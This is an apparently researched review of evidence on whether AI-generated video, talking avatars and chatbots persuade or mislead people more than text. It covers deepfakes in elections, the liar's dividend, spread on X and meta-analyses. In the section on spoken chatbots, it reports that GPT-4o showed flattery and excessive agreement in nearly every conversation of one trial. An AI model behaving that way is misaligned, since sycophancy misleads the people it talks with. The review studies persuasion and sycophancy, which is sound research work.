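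Information seems to matter less when the aim is to make people act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions. The chatbots raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The ability of text to present arguments may therefore be less of an advantage when the aim is to change behaviour, and a voice or a face could add more.

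### "Four times" a political advertisement

One widely quoted result seems to compare chatbots directly with video. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections.

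Those dates show that the benchmark came from earlier research. The detailed contents list of the study's supplement includes no group that watched an advertisement. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee describes the comparison as one with "known benchmarks". The advertising figures therefore come from other elections and other voters. Campaign advertisements commonly last 30 seconds or a minute, so the chatbot had at least six times as long to persuade people. Per minute, it may have been no more persuasive than the advertisements, though six minutes of advertisements wouldn't necessarily have six times the effect of one.

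The 3.9-point figure also covers only likely Trump voters, who had more room to move towards Harris than her own supporters did. If the advertising average includes people who already supported the advertised candidate, their inclusion lowers it. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have made them more wary, but it also means they had agreed to hear the argument, unlike many people who see a campaign advertisement.

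The comparison can help a campaign choose between a long chat and a short advertisement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of modality. Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment gives clearer evidence about what makes a chatbot persuasive. A chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it had to avoid them. Banning facts did not significantly change the effect of the chatbot supporting his opponent, Mark Carney, or the effects on vote choice in a similar experiment in Poland.

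### Chatbots that speak

Researchers have tested spoken conversation far less. OpenAI ran an early trial of GPT-4o's voice in 2024 and reported that neither its recorded clips nor its live conversations were more persuasive than a human speaker's. The trial didn't compare the voice with the same model's text, so it didn't show whether speaking made the model more persuasive.

A newer trial, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group that recorded its own views without talking to the AI. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a position to maintain but did not tell it to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards whichever position it held, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist.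 Opinions also became more pro-feminist when the model had no assigned position.

Frantzi and colleagues also found flattery and excessive agreement in nearly every conversation. This behaviour affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed. A warm voice might likewise make a chatbot more pleasant without making it more persuasive, but the trial had no text group to test this.

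In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), text and spoken conversations each persuaded people more than control conversations did. However, only 24 people had the spoken version, and they could read a transcript as they talked, so the result can't show what speech added.

### Adding a face

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared talking avatars with a text chatbot in an experiment at the MIT Media Lab. They assigned 576 Americans to six groups of about 95. Four groups spoke with an avatar: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after, participants answered questions about their environmental attitudes and chose one product from each of four pairs. The products in each pair had matching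 prices, but one had less packaging.

| Group | Rise in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Rise in environmental attitudes (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | 0.27 |

All four avatars increased low-packaging choices more than the text chatbot did. The avatar of an unnamed woman was the closest match to the text chatbot, because both had similar instructions, the same facts and no special identity. After adjustment for participants' starting scores and characteristics, she increased low-packaging choices by 0.40 out of four more than the chatbot did, or 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 17 points).

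Attitudes changed less consistently. Only the whale raised environmental attitudes significantly compared with no conversation, and none of the avatars changed support for climate policies or willingness to donate. The unnamed woman's advantage over the text chatbot on attitudes was 0.11 on the seven-point scale, or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from roughly −1 to 5. That interval includes both zero and the 2-to-3-point advantage of video over text that Wittenberg and colleagues found, so the experiment is compatible with either a small advantage for avatars or none.

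The product result has other possible explanations. The avatar groups saw a character, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their replies, while the text group did none of these, and any one of them could have caused the difference. For example, saying aloud that refill pouches are a good idea may commit people more than typing it. The effect may also have little to do with video, because the researchers generated the characters with an image model and the system used "static visual assets". No money changed hands, and participants made their second round of choices soon after a conversation about packaging.

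The text chatbot was also not very persuasive. It had almost the same effect on product choices as no conversation, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' text chatbots moved opinions by around 10 points. The MIT chatbot mostly asked people to reflect, and its instructions were to give figures only on request, apart from one comparison involving refills. The avatars followed the same rule about figures, so the test was fair in that respect. But the experiment doesn't show that an avatar would be more persuasive than a text chatbot that fills its replies with facts.

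About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only the whale group still made significantly more low-packaging choices than the group without a conversation. Some participants had spoken with their assigned avatar again in the meantime, so the difference may not be a lasting effect of the first conversation.

### Meeting an older self

An earlier experiment, which also involved Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, found little difference between formats. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three groups talk for about seven minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older. One group typed to it, another spoke with a clone of their own voice, and the third spoke with an animated portrait whose lips moved. A control group talked with a neutral voice that did not play their older self.

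The main outcome was how connected people felt to their future selves. Compared with the control group, this rose by 0.76 points with the voice, 0.74 with the avatar and 0.60 with text. The three formats did not differ significantly on this measure or in how persuasive people found them. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that designers don't need costly avatars for this purpose.

The experiment was too small to show that the formats are equally effective. With 23 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations, which is ten times video's advantage on attitudes in the political advertisements. The text version also displayed the participant's aged portrait, so it was text with a picture. If seeing one's own older face causes most of the effect, all three formats should have similar effects.

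The results of *Future You* and the MIT experiment are therefore compatible. The two studies measured different outcomes: how close people felt to an imagined self, and which products, such as shampoo, they chose. The text version of *Future You* also worked, which left an avatar less room for improvement than in the MIT experiment, where the text chatbot had no detectable effect on product choices.

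### Combining interaction and modality

A full comparison would need at least four groups: fixed text, fixed video, a text chatbot and a conversational video avatar. None of these studies included all four. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments compared fixed text with a text chatbot, Wittenberg and colleagues compared fixed text with fixed video, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn compared a text chatbot with talking avatars.

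The gains from conversation and video can be added together only if they are independent. In that case, if a fixed text moves opinions by 7 points, conversation adds 3 and video adds another 2.5, a conversing video avatar should move them by 12.5. If conversation and video both work by holding people's attention, having both may add little to having one. But a face might matter more when it responds to what a person has just said, which would make the combined effect larger.

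Speech may also reduce a chatbot's main advantage. At 150 words a minute, reading one of the unrestricted AI's 294-word messages aloud would take about two minutes, and few people would listen for that long without interrupting. Frantzi and colleagues capped their chatbot's replies at 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words. That is closer to the length of the restricted AI's messages, which lowered its result against the debaters by 4 points. A voice and face that added 2 or 3 points might not make up for the loss. An avatar could avoid this trade-off by showing written evidence on the screen while it talks, but that would no longer be a comparison between text and video.

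Even with all four groups, researchers could not keep the conversations identical in content, because participants help decide what they talk about. In *Future You*, 53% of the messages in the text version concerned careers and business, while people who spoke with the avatar most often reflected on life and the future. In Harwick, residents might question a text chatbot about the cost of the housing scheme but tell a friendly avatar about their own search for a home. Any difference in persuasion would then come partly from the modality and partly from the different conversations it led to.

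## Evidence from elections, platforms and field experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put a message in front of people and then asked them about it. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to watch and what to share. They see some messages repeatedly and others never, and they also hear from the other side. A format with a small advantage per viewer can still change opinion more if more people pay attention to it:

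average change in a population = share of people who watch or read × average change among them

Suppose a post about the Harwick housing scheme appears in every resident's feed. If 10% read a written version that moves them by 2 points on a 0–100 scale, the average resident moves by 0.2 points. If 15% watch a video that moves them by 4 points, the average is 0.6. The video has twice the effect per viewer and three times the total effect, because more residents watch it. Even so, 0.6 points is very little.

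The additional viewers may be people whose opinions can't shift much further. If residents who already distrust the mayor share the bribe clip with one another, it can get thousands of views without changing many minds. Repetition could also keep the damage from fading. The ratings of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma recovered in an experiment, but PsyPost points out that people in it could step away from the false information.

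### What spreads on X

Much of the data on how falsehoods spread comes from Community Notes, a system on X that lets users add notes to misleading posts. A note is displayed only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 82,076 posts that received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to classify the posts from the text of the notes, and 6,024 (about 7%) were classified as AI-generated.

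| | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an image | 54% | 43% |
| Contains a video | 33% | 26% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Low believability, as judged by a language model | 77% | 62% |
| Average followers of the author | 596,041 | 881,884 |

The AI-generated posts came from smaller accounts but spread further. They had 40% more impressions (the number of times X displayed a post) and 17% more reposts on average. After adjusting for topic, media type, the poster's follower count and other factors, Drolsbach and colleagues estimated the differences at 12% and 16%.

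In the same analysis, posts with images had 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos had 46% more. However, images were associated with slightly fewer impressions. People may also attach a video because something dramatic has happened, and the event itself may attract the reposts.

As in the experiments, sharing is poor evidence of belief, and an impression doesn't show that anyone read the post. Posts that the language model rated as more believable had fewer likes and impressions than those it rated as least believable. Human coders mostly agreed with the model's ratings, but the researchers did not ask people who saw the posts on X how believable they found them. The data may also leave out the most convincing fakes. If nobody recognised an image as AI-generated, it would either have no note or count as ordinary misinformation.

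*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts with images or videos, up to January 2026. Decontextualised material made up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos. AI-generated material made up 16% and 13% respectively, though its volume was rising.

Chrysidis and colleagues counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies together ranked in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral videos as among all videos. These ratios imply that decontextualised material still accounted for roughly 55% of viral images and 73% of viral videos. It also drew more reposts and replies relative to likes than AI-generated posts, which drew mostly likes.

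This limits how much experiments on fabricated images can explain about visual misinformation. The falsehood in a decontextualised post is usually in the caption, so the post misleads partly through text. The experiment with the missile strike and the peace deal is more relevant to such posts than the many studies that tested only deepfakes.

Corrections also reach people less reliably on X than in experiments. Half of the AI-generated videos had been online for at least 11 hours before anyone wrote a note about them. Raters agreed on a note for only 36% of these videos, though this was higher than the rate for other misleading videos.

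Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report by a British fact-checking charity, covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers judged that 46 of them had real potential to cause a specific harm, such as financial loss or social unrest, and the other 66 had little or none. Another version of the report, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), adds that more of the items were on Facebook but they spread further on X. The researchers estimated exposure and possible harm but did not measure how many viewers believed the items.

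Replies to a post give some indication of what people believed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on an AI-generated recording about Sudan's war. About 37% of the comments expressed distrust of the source, 15% supported the person in the recording, and only 10% mentioned AI. People mostly rejected the post because it conflicted with their politics, and some believed the recording but not the story told about it. Commenters are unlikely to represent everyone who saw the post, because people who quietly believed it had no reason to reply.

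### More clicks for a talking avatar

Platform data can't show whether video itself attracts attention, because posts with videos differ from other posts in many ways. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on WhatsApp. They sent advertisements to 21,328 customers of an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. One group received an AI-generated video in which an avatar of the brand's ambassador gave a message based on the customer's purchase history. Another received a personalised image with text, and a third received a generic video.

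In *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), personalised video raised the share of customers who clicked by 9.4 percentage points over a personalised image and 6.5 points over a generic video. The generic video therefore outperformed the personalised image by about 2.9 points. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that gap is at most 1.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Video seems to have attracted more clicks even without personalisation, although the advertisements also differed in content.

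Kapoor and Kumar's own summary gives the gains in percentage points, but Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* reports them as 9.4% and 6.5%, which could be read as much smaller relative gains. If 20% of customers clicked on the image, a gain of 9.4 percentage points would raise the rate to 29.4%, while a relative gain of 9.4% would raise it to only 21.9%.

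Clicks are good evidence of attention but weak evidence of belief. A customer might click because the products look useful or because she wonders how the company got its ambassador to greet her by name, so a click doesn't show whether she thinks better of the products. In Harwick, a resident might click on the bribe clip because it looks fake. The advertisements also didn't try to make customers believe anything false. Each customer received only one, and Kapoor and Kumar warn that the effect could fade as such videos become common.

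AI has made personalised video cheap enough to send to thousands of people, as personalised text has long been. According to the MIT brief, 100,000 personalised videos would cost an estimated $220,000 with AI ($2.20 each), compared with $12 million without it.

### What happened in 2024

To show that a fake changed an election, a researcher would need to know how many people saw it (exposure) and how many voted differently as a result. It also helps to know how many believed it (deception), but this isn't strictly necessary, because viewers can think less of a politician after watching a video they know is fake. Exposure is the easiest of the three to count, and many reports include only that.

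Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Their main reason is that mass persuasion of any kind is difficult. They cite researchers who analysed 40 field experiments, ran nine more, and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in US general elections is zero. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how favourably people viewed the candidates.

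Simon and Altay also point out that campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want, and that many people form party loyalties early in life. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars can barely change votes, a few deepfakes are unlikely to do much better. The comparison between the Warren deepfake and an attack advertisement supports the same conclusion.

One possible objection is that removing all political advertisements removes those of both sides, whose effects may have cancelled out. Most of the evidence also comes from general elections, where voters can rely on party labels. A false story could matter more in a primary or a small-town mayoral race, where people know less about the candidates. Fabricated scandals may also differ from conventional advertising because they give voters something new to consider.

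The objection that image generators are getting better is weaker, because Simon and Altay's argument depends more on how voters behave than on how realistic the fakes are. Their evidence makes large swings unlikely, but it is much less informative about small effects, which could decide a close race even if no one could detect them. In another of their examples, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable American voters did produce small changes in turnout.

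### The 2026 midterms

Political advertisers used AI far more openly in the 2026 US midterms. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identifies at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May, and puts spending on them at just under $80 million. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that a month later the total had passed 200 advertisements and $100 million. This spending was about 1% of the more than $10 billion spent on campaign advertising. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes advertisements featuring defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

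One of the most prominent advertisements came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, reports that the script drew on Talarico's real remarks but changed some wording and removed context. A notice that the ad used AI appeared only after 20 seconds.

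Spending gives a rough idea of exposure, but deception is harder to judge. Few viewers probably thought the footage of Talarico rewriting the Bible was real. They could more easily have believed he said every word, and a notice that AI generated "certain video content" doesn't identify which words are his. A survey would need separate questions about the scene and the quotations.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Talarico was among the candidates who featured in the most deepfakes. He won the election, so the advertisements did not defeat him, but they may still have lost him votes. They may also have lost Paxton some. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told Walker that voters distrust AI and that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotes alone.

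Kreps's suggestion implies that text or authentic footage would work better than generated video in this case. A campaign could test this by randomly assigning areas to each version and comparing the votes. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns still have much to experiment with.

### Dismissing real footage as fake

Deepfakes can also help wrongdoers, who can claim that genuine evidence is fake. Legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. The encyclopaedia article *Liar's dividend* gives the example of Guy Reffitt, charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the January 2021 riot, whose lawyer argued that evidence against him might be AI-generated. Doubts can also spread without a guilty person encouraging them. The article lists a New York Times report from March 2026 about a "proof of life" video that Benjamin Netanyahu posted while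 AI was making people doubt what was real.

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, tested whether such claims work. In two of its five experiments, 6,935 Americans either watched a real clip of a former politician saying something embarrassing or read a transcript. Some then read a rebuttal in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One kind of rebuttal said it was hard to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each rebuttal raised support for the politician compared with no response.

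| Rebuttal | Transcript, 2021 | Transcript, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of participants who read the transcript without a rebuttal said they would not support the politician. Either rebuttal lowered this to 32–34%. These false rebuttals were generally less effective against video, which fits the finding that people believe authentic video more readily than its transcript. If the Harwick mayor really had taken a bribe, she could deny a newspaper report more easily than a recording.

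But video's advantage is uncertain for rebuttals that blame opponents. In 2022, the effects of these rebuttals on readers and viewers differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error about twice as large. The rebuttals did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, even when they raised support. They may have given supporters an excuse to stay loyal without convincing them that the story was false.

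In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found that politicians can benefit from dismissing a genuine video as a deepfake. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more likely to think the video was manipulated.

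Schiff and colleagues compared a politician's lie about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology confirms the accusation, so it may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. People's belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The German participants were also less likely to know the politicians, whereas Schiff and colleagues' participants were somewhat familiar with half of the clips.

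Real video may become easier to deny as people see more realistic fakes. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Walker that he worries less about people falling for AI-generated media than about bad actors dismissing real footage. Both experiments that compared video with text took place before realistic video generators were widely available. Repeating them with the same clips and rebuttals would show whether video still has the same advantage over text.

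### Perceived exposure and trust in elections

If people start to doubt everything they see, they may also lose confidence in elections. In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) surveyed 1,003 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, people who reported more frequent exposure to suspected AI-generated campaign material had less confidence in the election.

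The surveys don't show that AI-generated material caused the lower confidence. Someone who already thinks elections are rigged may be quicker to suspect that a campaign video is fake. People who spend hours reading about politics online may see both more synthetic material and more claims of fraud, in which case the fraud claims could explain their distrust.

Suspected exposure can also differ greatly from actual exposure. Some people suspect authentic footage, as some viewers of the unaltered virus lecture did, while others may miss convincing fakes and so not report them. Researchers could separate the effect of seeing fakes from the effect of suspecting them by randomly varying both the number of fakes in people's feeds and the warnings they receive, then measuring confidence in the election several weeks later.

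## Pooled results and the effect sizes they support

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. Researchers convert each result to a common unit, usually SDs, and give more weight to the more precise studies. A random-effects model also allows for the true effect to differ from study to study:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

weight = 1 ÷ (sampling variance + variance between studies)

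Large studies usually count for more in the pooled estimate because their sampling variance is small. But when studies disagree strongly, the variance between studies is much larger than the sampling variance, so a small study counts for almost as much as a large one.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, used this method to compare AI with human persuaders. The pooled difference was only 0.02 SD, but about 76% of the variation among their 12 effects was beyond what chance would produce (I²). An average near zero can therefore hide settings in which AI did clearly better or worse.

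Pooling works best when every study randomly assigned its own participants to text or video. If one set of studies tested text and another tested video, the gap between their averages also reflects differences in stories, audiences and questions. Suppose that 45% of people in the text studies believed a dull lie about a budget, and 35% of people in the video studies believed a lie about a bribe. The budget lie may be more plausible, and adding more studies of both kinds wouldn't remove that difference.

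### The case that text is the greater danger

A 2026 meta-analysis of AI-generated misinformation by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a consortium of more than 500 researchers, covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, more recent studies report higher perceived accuracy and credibility for AI-generated text, while scepticism towards deepfakes and other visual misinformation has grown. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) conclude on the panel's behalf that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI.

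Neither account quantifies the two trends. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report a range of 0.17 to 0.43 SD, but this measures how much advance explanations and reminders lowered the credibility of misinformation, not the difference between text and video.

The trends don't show whether video is more credible than text either, because they compare false content only with authentic content in the same medium. Suppose people find false AI text 0.1 SD more credible than true text, and deepfakes 0.1 SD less credible than authentic video. If authentic video is 0.26 SD more credible than text, as in the political advertisements that Wittenberg and colleagues tested, deepfakes would still be 0.06 SD more credible than the AI text. The trends also rest on few studies. If the 24 publications split evenly between text and visuals and between earlier and later years, each group would contain only six.

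A study's year of publication is also a poor guide to the age of its fakes. Barari and colleagues tested their Warren deepfakes in 2020 and published the final results in 2025. Valenzuela and Herasimenka give seven-fingered hands as an example of why people have become harder to fool, but we can learn little from that flaw about clips from current generators. Audiences may have become more sceptical while researchers kept showing them old fakes. In that case, credibility could rise again once experiments use newer ones.

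A deepfake's credibility is also an incomplete measure of the harm it could do. *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (von Sikorski and Hameleers, 2025) cites an experiment in which deepfakes that departed far from political reality were not credible but lowered opinions of the politician the most.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that the IPIE's estimates understate the danger of text because most of the studies used fixed passages, which are less persuasive than chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments support the claim that chatbots are more persuasive, but video can become interactive too.

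The conclusion has better support from experiments that randomly assigned people to different formats. In most of them, people found fake text about as credible as fake video, and participants in Groh and colleagues' study had more trouble recognising fabricated speeches in transcripts than on video. These results are a good reason not to neglect text, which is also cheaper to produce in bulk, but they don't show that text is more dangerous.

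Many experts would disagree with the IPIE. In *The Mitigation Paradox*, Loth and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 experts in 21 countries, and 78% rated election-related video deepfakes the most urgent risk. The survey shows what experts fear, and some of them may share the popular assumption that video is more persuasive than text.

### Emotion, sharing and memory

*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from 10 countries. Deepfakes heightened emotions, and their effects on credibility and sharing depended on media literacy. People who were more skilled at judging what they see in the media found deepfakes less credible and were less willing to share them.

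*Feeling more and believing less*, an account from Kang's university, UT San Antonio, describes the emotional effect as a comparison with "traditional videos or text". The pooled result therefore combines the emotional effect of fabricating a video with that of using video instead of text. The topics also ranged from scams to health campaigns and revived historical figures, and someone moved by a clip of a long-dead leader speaking may know that it is artificial.

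Hameleers and van der Meer compared formats directly and found no difference in emotion for either story. Their finding is compatible with the pooled result if deepfakes mostly arouse emotion in other settings, such as entertainment. The theory about emotional arousal also predicts more sharing, but the clearest result on sharing concerns media literacy. Kang has called for research on votes, activism and financial decisions instead of stated intentions to share.

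*Fake memories*, by Schincariol, Otgaar and colleagues, combined 13 articles on fake news and found that nearly 40% of participants reported at least one false memory. This rate doesn't measure a difference between formats, and it depends on how many stories each person saw. In the larger Irish experiment, for example, the text produced false memories in 22% of readers. If each of two stories did the same, independently of the other, 39% of people who read both would report at least one false memory.

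### Adding images to text

Seo (2020), in *Meta-Analysis on Visual Persuasion*, asked a narrower question and got a more interpretable answer. Every study compared text plus a still image with the same text alone, and measured attitudes, intentions, behaviour or how effective people thought the message was. The 20 effects came from 12 studies with 2,452 participants. Seo reported them as correlations (r), which convert to SDs like this:

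effect in SD units = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

The pooled correlation was 0.055, or 0.11 SD, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.27 SD. Adding an image might therefore have no effect, or it might help more than video did in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments.

Individual correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.46. The results Seo lists imply that about 69% of the variation among them (I²) comes from differences in the true effects rather than sampling error, and that the true effects have a spread of roughly 0.28 SD. Given that spread and an average effect of 0.11, adding an image would make the message less persuasive about a third of the time.

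Some of the disagreement comes from four effects that Kisielius and Sternthal published in 1984, three of them negative. Their participants saw a 14-page advertisement for a new shampoo, illustrated with line drawings, and had to spend five seconds on each page. Seo suspects that the forced viewing weakened the images. Without these effects, the estimate for advertisements rises from 0.05 to 0.34 SD and becomes significant. Pooling the other 16 effects of all kinds by the same method gives about 0.20 SD, nearly double the estimate that includes the four.

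Photographs had a small but significant effect (0.15 SD) and drawings had none. Positive images, such as smiling people, had a larger effect (0.38 SD), while negative ones, such as coffins and war casualties, had none. This resembles the difference between positive and negative claims in some truthiness experiments. But only four effects involved positive images, and Seo tested nine subgroups, which makes a chance finding more likely. None of the images came from an AI generator.

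### Effect sizes by outcome

The table lists estimates for each outcome. A positive figure means the picture, video or avatar had the larger effect, including a larger harmful effect on a politician. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals, some approximate, and span both experiments where a row contains two. Points are on a 0–100 scale, and dashes mark empty cells.

| Outcome | Comparison | Best estimate | Range | Studies | AI-made? |
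|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | Authentic video or transcript | 0.26 SD | 0.23 to 0.33 | Two large experiments, 72 clips (Wittenberg and colleagues) | No |
| Believability | Deepfake or headline | 0 pp | −4 to 4 | One large experiment, one politician (Barari and colleagues) | Yes, 2020 |
| Believability | Hoax as video or text | 25 pp | 8 to 42 | One small experiment, three stories (*Seeing Is Believing*) | No |
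| Claim judged true | Related photograph or none, in a mixed list | 6 pp | 4 to 10 | Several experiments, mostly trivia (Newman and colleagues) | No |
| Misperception | Deepfake or real clip, same false caption | 0.07 SD | −0.13 to 0.27 | One experiment, one post (*Beyond Credibility*) | Yes |
| Misperception | Fake video or text alone | – | – | – | – |
| Attitude | Text with or without an image | 0.11 SD | −0.04 to 0.27 | 20 effects, mostly small samples (Seo) | No |
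| Attitude | Authentic video or transcript | 0.08 SD | 0.05 to 0.16 | Two large experiments (Wittenberg and colleagues) | No |
| Attitude to a politician | Deepfake or headline | 2.9 points | −0.2 to 6 | One large experiment, draft figures (Barari and colleagues) | Yes, 2020 |
| Attitude to a policy | Generated video or long text | No clear difference | – | One preregistered experiment (*Let's Get Reel*) | Yes |
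| Attitude | Talking avatar or text chatbot | 2 points | −1 to 5 | One experiment, about 190 people (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn) | Yes |
| Emotion | Deepfake or other formats | Higher | – | 24 experiments, mixed comparisons (Kang and Valadez) | Yes |
| False memory of news | Deepfake or text | 1 pp | −3 to 28 | Two experiments, one research group (Murphy and colleagues) | Yes, before 2025 |
| False childhood memory | Doctored photograph or none | −8 pp | −16 to 0 | 423 transcripts, mostly not randomised (Scoboria and colleagues) | No |
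| False childhood memory | False story with or without a class photograph | 42 pp | 16 to 69 | One experiment, 45 students (Lindsay and colleagues) | No |
| False memory of one's own photographs | AI edit or written claim | – | – | – | – |
| Willingness to share | Authentic video or transcript | 0.08 SD | 0.03 to 0.12 | Two large experiments (Wittenberg and colleagues) | No |
| Willingness to share with family | Hoax as video or text | 0.36 SD | 0 to 0.7 | One small experiment (*Seeing Is Believing*) | No |
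| Product choice | Talking avatar or text chatbot | 10 pp | 3 to 17 | One experiment, about 190 people (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn) | Yes |
| Votes cast | Fake video or text | – | – | – | – |

The best evidence on modality comes from authentic video, which accounts for all the narrowest ranges for attitudes and sharing. If half of readers believe the text version, an advantage of 0.26 SD for video would mean that about 60% of viewers believe the video. That 10-percentage-point gain is well outside the range for the Warren deepfakes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two teams' results.

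Some deepfake experiments found larger effects. Ching and colleagues describe two, one by Hwang and colleagues and one by Lee and Shin, in which people rated misinformation as more vivid and credible when it came as a deepfake than as text or text with a photograph. Including them would probably raise the estimate for believability, so a table built around the largest experiment can make the field look more settled than it is. Many of the 22 studies Ching and colleagues reviewed had no comparison without a deepfake, so they can't fill the table's empty cells.

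### What could bias the figures

The preference for publishing significant results, which probably inflated the early findings on brain images, can also inflate a pooled average. Suppose video's true advantage is 0.08 SD and a researcher tests it with 100 people per format. The measured advantage must be at least 0.28 SD to be significant, which is 3.5 times the true one. If only significant results are published, a meta-analysis of them will overstate video's advantage.

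Statistical checks can miss publication bias. Hölbling and colleagues found a warning sign (p = 0.018) using Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies have larger effects. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many missing studies would balance the set, added none. Neither check is very reliable with only 12 effects.

Publication bias in deepfake research might even favor null results. A finding that deepfakes deceive no more people than headlines do contradicts a popular fear, so it may be easier to publish than most null results. Jung (2026), in *Call*, asked other researchers for unpublished and null findings for a new meta-analysis, which should help reduce any bias. But the meta-analysis compares deepfakes with authentic video, so it won't settle whether either persuades more than text.

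Most of the experiments also used few messages, so their ranges leave out most of the variation between stories. If video's advantage varied between scandals as much as the effect of images varied in Seo's data, the range for attitudes towards Warren would widen from about 3 points either side of the estimate to about 17 for a new scandal. That is probably too wide, since Seo's studies also differed in their participants and questions.

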